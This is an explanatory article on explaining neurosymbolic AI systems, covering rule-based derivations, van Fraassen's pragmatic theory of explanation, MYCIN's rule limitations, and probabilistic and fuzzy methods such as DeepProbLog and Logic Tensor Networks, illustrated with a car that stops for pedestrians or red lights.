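# Explaining AI systems that combine logic with machine learning, and why a good explanation depends on context

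## How logic and learning are combined, and what counts as an explanation

A neurosymbolic system is an AI system that uses both a neural network and explicit symbolic rules to learn or to produce its output. Usually the network processes raw data such as images, sound or free text, and the rules are used for reasoning. Researchers combine the two for several reasons, including safety and the hope of learning from less data. The reason most relevant to explanation is that people can read rules. When a system reaches a decision by applying rules to named facts, a person can go through the steps afterwards and dispute one of them. The wider effort to make AI decisions understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI, and much of it deals with networks that contain no rules.

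### Weights and rules

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. For a camera image, the input is a list of pixel brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the output. In training, a program compares the outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The middle layers learn to compute features that help with the task, so nobody has to write a description of a traffic light, for example. This is why networks do so much better than hand-written rules on images, sound and ordinary language.

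The drawback is that these features have no names. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in July 2026, gives three reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. A network's knowledge is spread over a great many weights, so no single weight stands for "red light". Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so small changes interact in complicated ways. A large network can also rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned. For example, it might brake for a zebra crossing rather than for the people on it.

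A neural network's decisions are hard to explain even when nothing about the network is secret. An engineer could print every multiplication behind one braking decision, and the printout would be complete and accurate but would not contain the word "pedestrian". The people who build a network can hardly explain its decisions better than anyone else. Stan and colleagues recall that after DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, David Silver of DeepMind admitted that he had no insight into the choice until much later analysis.

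A logical rule connects statements with words such as "if", "and", "or" and "not". The statements are made of symbols, which are names with an agreed meaning, and each statement is true or false in a given situation. A conclusion follows from a rule and some facts, and a person can check that step without knowing anything about the machine that carried it out. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could show its users which rules had led to a diagnosis. But such systems were brittle, and they could not start from raw input such as a photograph, so someone had to supply the facts as statements.

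Rules can also be hard to understand. Stan and colleagues point out that comprehension depends on the rules' logical form, the size of the rule set and how its terms relate to words the reader already uses. A rule with forty conditions may help only an auditor with a search tool.

### A car with two concepts and one rule

The standard toy example in this field is a car. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem of connecting symbols with the things they name, the car must stop whenever it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Under a slightly stronger rule, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so it may drive on when there is neither.

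The car takes a camera image as input and decides whether to stop or go, using two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". A concept is a named property that the system predicts from the raw input and then reasons with. A neural network called the concept extractor makes these predictions, and the rules that connect concepts to decisions are called the system's knowledge. People wrote the car's rules in advance, but other systems learn theirs.

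Suppose the extractor finds a red light and no pedestrian. Since there is a red light, the statement "there is a pedestrian or a red light" is true; since that statement is true, the car stops. This chain of rule applications is the derivation of the decision. One true concept is enough to derive "stop", while "go" needs both to be false, so an explanation of why the car did not stop has to mention everything that could have stopped it. (Real extractors give probabilities rather than a plain yes or no, and the system has to carry these through the rule.)

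De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, put the general pattern into a formula. They call each way of assigning truth values to the symbols an interpretation. Two concepts allow four interpretations, and "pedestrian or red light" is true in three of them. The logic selects interpretations, the network attaches a degree of belief to each, and the system adds up the beliefs of the selected ones:

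$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega} l(\varphi, \omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi, \omega)$$

Here φ is the logical formula, ω runs over the interpretations, *l* is zero for every interpretation the logic rules out, and *b* is the belief, which depends on the network's weights θ. The full definition uses an integral instead of the sum so that it also covers continuous quantities. The two researchers list 26 published systems that fit the scheme with different choices of logic and belief.

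How one should read an explanation depends on the logic used. In ordinary logic, an "or" statement is true only if at least one of its parts is true. In the fuzzy logic of Łukasiewicz, where truth comes in degrees, "or" adds the degrees of its parts, up to a maximum of 1. De Smet and De Raedt illustrate this with the sentence that a mathematician is happy only if there is coffee or a publication. In Łukasiewicz's logic, half a coffee and half a publication permit complete happiness, so a reader who takes the "or" in its everyday sense will misread the derivation.

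In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count an AI system as part of the field only if its symbols have defined operations, as in logic, programs and database queries, and those operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or prediction. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning in English does not qualify unless it also writes something like a database query that a separate engine runs.

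### Faithful and post-hoc, local and global

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the system actually computed. The car's derivation is faithful to the rule step because the car used that step to reach its decision.

If a single network maps images straight to "stop" or "go" without the rule, any explanation must be post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it for a finished model. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) approximate a complex model near one input with a simpler one. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to the output. Such a map might highlight the corner of the image where the traffic light hangs, but a passenger still could not tell whether the network had responded to the lamp or to the pole. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but the way they are produced doesn't guarantee it. For example, a small decision tree might give the same answer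 as the braking network on every test image but reach it in a different way.

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole system. The derivation "red light, therefore stop" is local, while the car's rule is global, at least for everything that happens after the extractor has run. A decision tree can provide both kinds of explanation, since the whole tree describes a model's behaviour and a single path through it accounts for one case.

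### Three places for the symbols

Stan and colleagues sort the field by the moment at which symbols come in.

Extraction takes place after training. It leaves the network unchanged and searches for a set of rules, a tree or a short program whose outputs approximate the network's. For the car, this would mean fitting rules to the behaviour of the trained stop-or-go network. The explanation is post-hoc, and its value depends on how closely the rules match the network's behaviour.

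In injection, the symbols act during training. The usual method adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, which becomes *L* + λ*L*<sub>sym</sub>. Here *L* is the ordinary error on the task, *L*<sub>sym</sub> measures how badly the outputs break the rules, and λ sets how much *L*<sub>sym</sub> counts. This would penalise the car's network whenever it gave high scores to both "pedestrian" and "go" for the same image. A larger λ makes the network follow the rules more closely, but can reduce accuracy if the rules are incomplete or wrong. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) warns that a penalty permits trade-offs, so it does not guarantee that the network will obey the rules on future inputs. The paper also warns that once the knowledge is in the weights, nobody can inspect the reasoning when the system is in use.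 Some injection methods do provide a guarantee, by building hard constraints into the network's architecture.

A hybrid uses symbols in every prediction. The car with its extractor and rule is the simplest kind of hybrid, a pipeline from network to rules. Other hybrids turn the rules into layers of the network, or let the network call a logical solver when needed. A hybrid produces its trace as it decides, so no separate procedure has to reconstruct it.

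The three categories have no sharp borders, and one system can combine them all. Stan and colleagues first classified a paper on counterfactual explanations as injection, then reclassified it after an audit.

Their review also shows how the work divides. They searched four bibliographic databases for publications from January 2017 to June 2025, starting from about 50,000 records, and kept to highly ranked journals and conferences. Software then grouped 3,749 reports by topic and picked 535 to represent them. Full-text assessment left 262 studies, and experts added 11 more during peer review. Of the resulting 273 studies, 79 extract symbols, 71 inject them and 123 are hybrids. Adding up the yearly counts gives this picture:

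| Period | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 (27%) | 11 (42%) | 8 (31%) | 26 |
| 2020–2022 | 37 (37%) | 18 (18%) | 46 (46%) | 101 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 (24%) | 42 (29%) | 69 (47%) | 146 |
| Whole period | 79 (29%) | 71 (26%) | 123 (45%) | 273 |

These numbers only partly support the shift that Stan and colleagues see in them, from explaining black boxes to building systems that are explainable by design. The share of hybrids jumped around 2020 and has barely changed since. After that, injection's share grew by as much as extraction's fell, but extraction studies still appeared slightly faster than before, with 35 in two and a half years compared with 37 in three. The earliest row covers only 26 papers, so its shares are not very reliable. The selection software also favoured variety, so the shares describe a deliberately mixed sample, not the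 whole field. The one outside check, a 2024 review by Ciatto and colleagues, covers two of the columns. It found 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods, which is almost the same ratio.

Every paper in the JAIR review is there because it bears on explanation, so the review cannot tell how much neurosymbolic research cares about explanation in the first place. Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, looked at the field in general and put the share of work on explainability and trustworthiness at 28%. It is easy to read too much into this figure. Colelough and Regli started from 392 candidate papers from 2020 to 2024, set aside 225 for which they found no public code, and dropped nine more on closer reading. That left 158 papers, of which 44 fell into the category. (Their abstract gives 167 papers, the number before the last nine dropped out.)

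The category is also loose. It covers trustworthiness as well as explainability, and one example is a method for keeping summaries factual, which does not explain how a system reached a decision. But a system with perfectly readable rules would not count if its paper focused on accuracy. So the 28% measures what researchers chose to write about, in papers with public code, and is little guide to what their systems could show a user. The overlap between categories is perhaps more informative, as only nine papers fell under both explainability and logic.

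### Where the derivation stops

As Marra and colleagues point out, a derivation faithfully explains the symbolic steps from the concepts to the decision, but not how the neural network arrived at the concepts. In De Smet and De Raedt's formula, it explains *l* but not *b*. If a passenger asks why the car stopped, the derivation provides the answer "red light". It doesn't explain why the car took that patch of the image for a red light, and it would look exactly the same if the extractor had attached the name "red light" to something else.

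Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Marra and colleagues consider such systems typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, are much stricter. They graded 191 neurosymbolic studies on a five-step scale of explainability and put 74 in the lowest grade, 110 in the next and only seven in the upper three. One of the 74 describes a system with the same layout as the car's, in which a network predicts concepts such as colours, shapes or digits, and written rules derive the answer from them. Zhang and Sheng grant that its reasoning is explicit, but grade it low because the step from image to concept remains in the weights. That grade seems too harsh if the question is whether the car followed the right rule, but it is about right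 for an engineer who has to find out why the extractor missed a pedestrian.

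## Deciding who the explanation is for and what it must do

The derivation "red light, therefore stop" may satisfy a passenger but be almost useless to an engineer, although it is equally true for both. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's influential account, an explanation answers a why-question, so whether it is good depends on which question it answers. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, adds that the same sentence can express different questions, depending on who says it and what they already know.

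### One sentence, three questions

Van Fraassen describes a why-question by three components, which he writes as

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the topic, the statement that the asker takes to be true and wants explained. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as "the car stopped" and "the car drove on". *R* is the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the asker wants. Van Fraassen illustrates *R* with the question of why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both proper answers, but the first gives a mechanism and the second a function.

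A direct answer has the form "*P<sub>k</sub>*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic *P<sub>k</sub>* is true, that the alternatives are false and that *A* is true. The word "because" adds only that *A* is the kind of reason the asker wanted.

Suppose the car from the previous section brakes at a green light. A red shop sign hangs behind the traffic light, so the extractor gives "red light" a high probability and the rule yields "stop". A van runs into the back of the car, and three people ask, "Why did the car stop?"

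The passenger wants to know what in the street made the car stop instead of driving on. "It mistook a shop sign for a red light" answers her question.

The engineer already knows the rule, so he learns nothing new from the derivation. He wants to know why the extractor reported a red light this evening when it reported none at the same junction yesterday. He needs facts about the image and the training data. A good answer might be that the shop had just switched on its sign for the first time, and that the training images contained hardly any lit signs near traffic lights.

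The accident investigator asks why the car braked hard rather than slowing gradually. Her relevance relation includes both the software and people's decisions, such as the manufacturer's choice to let a single camera trigger full braking. So the three people asked about different topics, although they used the same five words.

Some why-questions need a correction instead of an answer. According to Van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. If the car's log shows that the passenger pressed the brake pedal herself, the question of why the software stopped the car does not arise. A program that produces an explanation for every request would explain a stop that the software never made.

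When the question does arise, Van Fraassen judges an answer in several ways. An answer that contradicts the background knowledge is out. Otherwise one asks how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. For the last of these he uses the notion of screening off: *C* screens off *A* from *B* if

$$P(B \mid C, A) = P(B \mid C)$$

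In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, because women tend to apply to departments that reject more applicants. Within each department, the rates are about the same. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, we learn nothing more about her rejection from the fact that she is a woman.

A busy junction may make the car more likely to stop, but it makes no further difference once we know that the extractor reported a red light. That report also screens off the shop sign, since the rule stops the car whatever caused the report. Yet the sign is still the better answer for the passenger, who asked what in the street made the car stop. For van Fraassen, being screened off doesn't count against an answer if the rival answers a different question. He is less confident in these criteria than in the rest of his theory, gives no formula for combining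 them and doubts that a single score would be useful.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

The builders of expert systems faced the same problem in practice. MYCIN, which advised on serious bacterial infections, could show doctors the rules behind a diagnosis. When it asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could also type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. These explanations faithfully reflected the system's reasoning.

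William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN's rules into teaching material for medical students and found that the rules alone were not enough. In a 1983 paper, he discussed a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and discolours them. Without that reason, a student could follow the rule but couldn't judge when an infection was dangerous enough to justify breaking it.

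Other rules left out the strategy behind them. One checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age condition was there to keep the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but on the screen it looked like another piece of medical evidence. The number of rules made matters worse. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), the rule sets that people wrote for expert systems became too complex for users to understand easily.

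William Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons. He thought they were missing because programmers use medical reasons to decide what the code should do, then write down only the code. His system XPLAIN, also from 1983, generated a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. It built the program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general treatment principles, and recorded how it arrived at each step. When the finished program prompted the user for a patient's calcium level, it could also display the reason, which was that high calcium together with digitalis can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. This approach required someone to write down the facts and principles in a form the machine could use.

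Like the tetracycline rule, the car's rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", leaves out the reason behind it. Someone who asks why the car is waiting at a red light on an empty road will be told only that the light is red. The real reason is traffic law, which the rule doesn't mention. If anyone is likely to ask for such reasons, the developers have to store them with the rules, because nobody can recover them from the derivation later.

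### Modern accounts of context

Later research on explainable AI often started from an algorithm rather than a user. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, including Clancey, complain in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) that most proposed systems give everyone the same generic explanation, on the assumption that it helps.

Tim Miller's 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology did much to return attention to the person asking for an explanation. He stressed that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and some programs can now compute contrasts of this kind for a trained model. He also stressed that people expect one or two causes chosen from a very large number. As in ordinary conversation, the choice depends partly on what the listener already understands. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*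 that if you explain something your listener already understands, you may lead her to think that she hasn't understood it.

Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, contrasts universal with contextual explanation. The right explanation depends partly on how much technical detail the person needs. "A system application has malfunctioned" is enough for someone who only has to restart the computer, while a developer needs the name of the program and the fact that more than 40 documents were open. It also depends on which reason is relevant to the person. If a system advises someone not to drink milk, "it is a dairy product" is the right reason for a vegan and "it contains lactose" is the right one for a person with lactose intolerance, although both are equally easy to understand.

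Michael concludes that developers can't finish such a system in the laboratory, because it has to learn from the explanations its users give it. That may suit an assistant that somebody uses every day, but it doesn't help a passenger on her first ride, whose question the manufacturer has to guess in advance.

Beaudouin and colleagues list four contextual factors to consider before choosing a technical method: the recipient of the explanation, the operational context, the harm the system could cause, and the legal and regulatory framework. Their example is also a car, a semi-autonomous one that doesn't slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can intervene. A crash investigation needs a detailed record of everything that went into the decision, which the driver couldn't use in the moment. An engineer debugging the system would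 also need more information than the driver's message contains.

They also consider cost, which van Fraassen does not. They count seven kinds, including the cost of creating and storing logs, and hold that an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefit to society exceeds these costs. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because a log has little benefit unless there is a crash.

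Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, propose judging whether an explanation has succeeded by what the audience can now work out. They define a system or prediction as explainable by a given explainer to a given audience, in a given conversation, to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences they need for the purposes at issue. Someone who has memorised a computer textbook but can't work out why a computer has stopped doesn't understand computers in this sense.

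This test can overturn a developer's assumptions about what needs explaining. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, which Sendak and colleagues built and deployed. Doctors wanted to know which data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. One might expect them to want to know what had caused the sepsis too, but they didn't, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

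In their main and more troubling case, researchers in China trained a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within a year, and it was right in 88% of cases outside its training data. The developers claimed that it had "good interpretability", which would reassure physicians and scientists about the different predictors. But a prediction of no recovery can contribute to a decision to end life support. Knowing which brain measurements matter in general may be enough for a scientist, but a family needs to know how far to trust the prediction for this one patient, and they can't learn that from the model's overall accuracy or a list of predictors.

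In this account, the people discussing whether a system is explainable determine which audience and purpose count. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree on whether it is explainable, because one is thinking of the scientist and the other of the family. Nyrup and Robinson see it as an advantage that their definition reveals such disagreements. The definition doesn't resolve them, and a hospital still has to decide whether it owes the family an explanation.

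*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework by treating an explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information, and applies this view to feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching about AI. Van Fraassen's analysis also supports treating explanation as an interaction. Once the passenger hears that the car mistook a sign for a red light, she may well ask why nobody had tested the car near shops, and that question has a new topic and a new contrast.

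### Can anything explain anything?

If the asker's interests decide what is relevant, any answer may seem acceptable as long as somebody finds it relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection in 1987, using the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year. If the relevance relation *R* is "astral influence", a true description of the positions of the stars and planets on that day counts as a relevant answer. Since van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on *R*, they concluded that in his theory almost anything can explain almost anything. Salmon and Kitcher (1997) maintain in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a reprint of their article, that attention to context alone cannot make the traditional problems of explanation disappear.

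Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that the objection overlooks a restriction in van Fraassen's book. He requires an explanatory factor to be relevant according to the science of the day, and only then uses context, including the asker's interests, to select among the factors that qualify. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do.

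The reply works even better for AI systems. In a hybrid like the car, the trace of each decision can play the role that accepted science plays for van Fraassen. Suppose the car braked on a Tuesday. The day of the week is not among the car's inputs and appears in none of its rules, so it cannot explain the braking, even to a passenger who is interested in it. The same principle holds for a network that has no rules, but it is harder to apply because someone has to find out which features of the input made a difference.

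Michael gives an example of an explanation that suits its audience but is false. A self-driving car swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist. The passengers assume that it swerved to avoid him, and they would gladly accept that explanation. In fact, the car swerved to celebrate the first anniversary of its manufacture. If explanations were judged only by how useful and satisfying they are, the passengers' explanation would be excellent, and the car would be back on the road the next day.

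One can see how far context reaches from the list of faults in Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. They agree that a good explanation depends on the goal, the recipient and the setting, and name seven things that can go wrong, with examples from credit scoring:

- An explanation is unfaithful if it cites stable employment although the model doesn't use it.
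- It is unstable if two runs of the same method on the same model and data name different features as important.
- It is irrelevant, incoherent or unnecessary if it gives the applicant the wrong amount of detail, confuses her, or lists a hundred features when an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan.
- It is revealing if it gives away the bank's secret income threshold.
- It is cherry-picked if the bank mentions her income but hides the fact that the model would have accepted her as a man.

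The recipient largely determines whether an explanation is irrelevant, incoherent or unnecessary, but not whether it is faithful. A statistician, for example, might welcome the hundred features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* explains that traditional theories can easily accept that people's interests determine what they want explained. Those theories are in trouble only if a stronger claim is true, that even once the question is completely specified, whether a given fact explains it still depends on someone's interests. Van Fraassen seems to have meant the stronger claim too. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace, so the shadow appears to explain the tower's height. His critics answer that the man's wish for such a shadow explains the height, rather than the shadow itself.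 Designers of AI explanations don't have to settle this dispute, because they need only the weaker claim, that the passenger and the engineer have asked different questions.

One weakness of the appeal to true statements is that useful explanations are often not strictly true. "The car stops when there is a pedestrian" is false, since the extractor sometimes misses one. A correct version would mention probabilities, a threshold and the test conditions, and few passengers would read it. Nyrup and Robinson's test can resolve this if we apply it to all the inferences people are likely to draw. The simple sentence is fine for a passenger who wonders why the car is waiting at a crossing, but dangerous for a pedestrian in dark clothes who infers that he can safely step in front of the car at night. So a simplification is acceptable only if it leads its audience to the right conclusions in the situations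 they will meet, and whoever offers it should be ready to give the longer version.

The cherry-picked loan explanation has the opposite defect. Every word of it may be true, but it leaves out the sentence about gender. Someone has to choose which true statements to include, and here the bank chooses and has an interest in the result. The bank cannot use context to excuse the omission, because the applicant wants to find out whether she can contest the decision, and the hidden sentence is the most relevant one for that purpose.

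Because van Fraassen's theory is restricted to accepted science, it also does little to settle some disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cases in which scientists agree that a model is true but argue about whether it explains anything. Engineers can have the same argument about an accurate saliency map of the braking decision. It helps to ask what they want to use the map for. It may be enough to show that the network was responding to the shop sign, but it won't show whether more training images would fix the fault.

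### Putting the requirement in writing

All this suggests that, before choosing a method, developers should write down who will ask, what the question is and what it contrasts with, what the asker will do with the answer, how much time there is, what is at stake and what evidence the answer must rest on. What the asker will do with the answer deserves the most care, since an answer that can't change what anybody does or believes is probably not worth producing. Time affects when to explain as well as how much to say. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues cite work on a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

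For the car that braked at the green light, the entries could look like this:

| | Passenger | Engineer | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and contrast | Why did the car stop rather than drive on? | Why did the extractor report a red light today but not yesterday? | Why did the car brake hard rather than slow down gradually? |
| Action that follows | Stay in the car or get out; report the fault | Add training images, change the extractor or add a second check | Establish the causes and recommend changes |
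| Time available | Seconds | Days | Months |
| Stakes | Her safety in the next few minutes | The same mistake in every car with this software | Liability, a possible recall and future injuries |
| Evidence required | The concept that triggered the rule, worded as something the car detected | Both days' images and concept probabilities, and a test with the sign covered up | Time-stamped records of images, probabilities, rules and brake commands, plus design documents and an independent repeat of the test |

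Even the passenger's short answer needs careful wording. Right after the crash, the car has no information showing that it misclassified a sign as a traffic light, or it would not have stopped. The most it can accurately display is "stopped: red light detected". "Stopped because the light was red" would be false, and she might repeat it to the police. The fuller answer about the sign has to come from a person who has looked at the images.

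The engineer's question is about the extractor, so a team that reads his column early will plan for tools that examine the network as well as the rules.

The car has to store the investigator's evidence before she asks for it. If it overwrites its images every ten minutes, no method of explanation can recover them. Her column therefore affects the car's design more than the other two columns do, and the law may require some of its entries.

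## Writing the rules in advance and explaining a decision by its derivation

Of the three people who asked why the car stopped, the engineer and the accident investigator need the probabilities behind the decision as well as the rule. A concept extractor produces a probability, such as 0.9 for "red light", but the car's rule uses only true and false, so the system needs a way to combine them. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name that does this with probability theory. The language extends ProbLog, in which a programmer writes uncertain facts with their probabilities, and rules that connect those facts. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply the probabilities.

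### Adding up the combinations

Suppose that for one camera frame the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. The car must stop if and only if at least one of them is present. If the two concepts are independent, the probability of each combination is a simple product:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
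| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

Three combinations require the car to stop, so the probability of "stop" is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give the general formula, which in a simpler notation is

$$P(q) = \sum_{c \,\models\, q} \;\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i)$$

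Here *q* is the decision and *n* is the number of concepts. The probability of *q* is the summed probability of every combination *c* of true and false concepts that, together with the rules, entails *q*. The factor *P*(*c<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of concept *i* if it is true in *c*, and 1 minus that probability if it is false.

On a real street, people tend to cross when the cars have a red light, so the two concepts are hardly independent. Assuming independence has little effect on the result in this frame, because the probability that at least one concept is present must lie between 0.9 and 1 however they are related. If each concept had a probability of 0.5, that probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, while the formula would give 0.75. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice. DeepProbLog's basic facts are independent, but a programmer can make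 two concepts dependent by writing rules that derive both from a shared cause.

To avoid listing every combination of fifty concepts, ProbLog works backwards from the question to find the facts and rules that could affect the answer, and drops the rest. In a burglar-alarm example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the question is whether Mary calls, so the program discards the fact about whether John hears the alarm. DeepProbLog then runs the network to get the probabilities. Next, the program rewrites the remaining rules as one logical formula and compiles it into a diagram whose alternatives never overlap. Finally, it replaces each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication, which produces an arithmetic circuit.

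The compilation step prevents double counting. Adding the probabilities of a red light (0.9) and a pedestrian (0.2) would give 1.1, because the case with both would count twice. The compiled rule is equivalent to "a red light, or else no red light but a pedestrian", which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

### Which account to report

The system has all these numbers when the car decides, and its designers have to choose which to show. The most likely single explanation of the stop is "red light, no pedestrian", with probability 0.72. Showing only that explanation leaves out every combination with a pedestrian, which together account for 0.20 of the 0.92 probability that the car should stop. Given that the car should stop, the probability of a pedestrian is therefore 0.20/0.92, or about 22%, yet the explanation rules one out.

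A derivation does better because it includes only the concepts it needs. "Red light, therefore stop" holds with or without a pedestrian, so it covers a probability of 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90. The missing 0.02 comes from the case with a pedestrian but no red light.

This works less well when no detection is strong. Suppose the extractor gives both concepts a probability of 0.4. The probability of "stop" is then 0.64, so a car that brakes when this probability exceeds one half will brake. But the most likely combination is now "neither", at 0.36, which leads to "go", and each of the two derivations of "stop" has a probability of only 0.4. If the display read "stopped: red light detected", it would name something that, by the extractor's own estimate, was probably not there. The accurate explanation is that two weak detections together made "stop" more likely than "go".

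To catch such cases, the car's log could also record how probable "stop" would have been without each concept. In the original frame, the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.2 without the red light, but only to 0.9 without the pedestrian, so the red light was decisive. In the second frame, removing either concept lowers it to 0.4, and the car would have driven on.

### Learning from decisions alone

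DeepProbLog can train the extractor without any pedestrian labels. For the car, it needs only camera frames labelled with the right decision. Training minimises the average of −ln *P*(*q*), where *q* is the right decision. The example frame contributes −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083 if the right decision is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if it is "go". Training corrects the network much more strongly in the second case.

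The arithmetic circuit also shows how much each concept affects the result. A small rise in the probability of a red light raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, because the red light makes a difference only if there is no pedestrian. For the pedestrian, the factor is 0.1. The chain rule of calculus carries these factors back to each weight θ in the network:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P(q)} \sum_i \frac{\partial P(q)}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta}$$

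A frame labelled "stop" therefore pushes "red light" upwards eight times as hard as "pedestrian", only because the extractor already favoured it. This helps if the extractor was right, but if it was wrong, training can reinforce a reasoning shortcut, in which the car makes correct decisions from concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

The standard test for this kind of learning uses pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, labelled only with their sum. The rule is ordinary addition, and the network has to learn from the sums what each digit looks like. Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being "0" and 0.1 of being "1", and the second image 0.2 of being "0" and 0.6 of being "1". The probability that the digits add up to 1 is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that a program that adds longer numbers can reuse the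 trained digit reader without further training.

### Other ways to use the same rule

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) proposes a form of injection in which the rule acts only as a training penalty. The car's network would output probabilities for "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop", and the penalty would be the negative logarithm of the probability that these outputs satisfy the rule. For the example frame, with "stop" as the known answer, the penalty is again −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083. Some rules also help with unlabelled data. If every image shows exactly one digit, for example, training can penalise a network for giving high probability to two digits at once. The paper reports results at or near the best of its time on three standard image collections when only some of the images had labels.

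As with other penalties, the finished network may still break the rule. It could give "red light" 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "stop" only 0.3. During training, the penalty for this contradiction would have been about 1.10, but the car doesn't compute the penalty on the road. Marra and colleagues describe adding a layer that checks the outputs against the rule during use and corrects or rejects those that break it. This gives a guarantee to the extent that the rule and the concepts are correct. An override by the layer would have a derivation, but the network's own decision still wouldn't.

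*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Neural networks compute the degrees for the concepts, and numerical operators replace "and", "or" and "not". Training then adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible. De Smet and De Raedt explain that the method evaluates a rule for a single set of truth degrees instead of adding up many combinations, which avoids much of the computation that probabilistic logic requires.

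The drawback is that equivalent rules can get different scores. A common operator for "or" is the probabilistic sum, *a* + *b* − *ab*. For the car it gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as before, so the problem doesn't appear in that example. Now let A be "there is a red light", with truth value 0.9. "A or A" means the same as A, but the operator scores it 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. In probabilistic logic both statements get 0.9, because the same combinations make them true. This repetition can easily be accidental. If two people write rules that both rely on the red light, the combined derivation may look more certain than a single detection justifies.

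Using the larger of the two values for "or" would solve this, since the larger of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. But in the example frame, training would then adjust only the red light's value, because small changes to the pedestrian's 0.2 would not affect the result. *logLTN* (2023), which studies how to compute these systems with logarithms, notes that not all fuzzy operators are suitable for training.

Rules about many cases at once involve a further choice. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives this formula for the truth of "for all":

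$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

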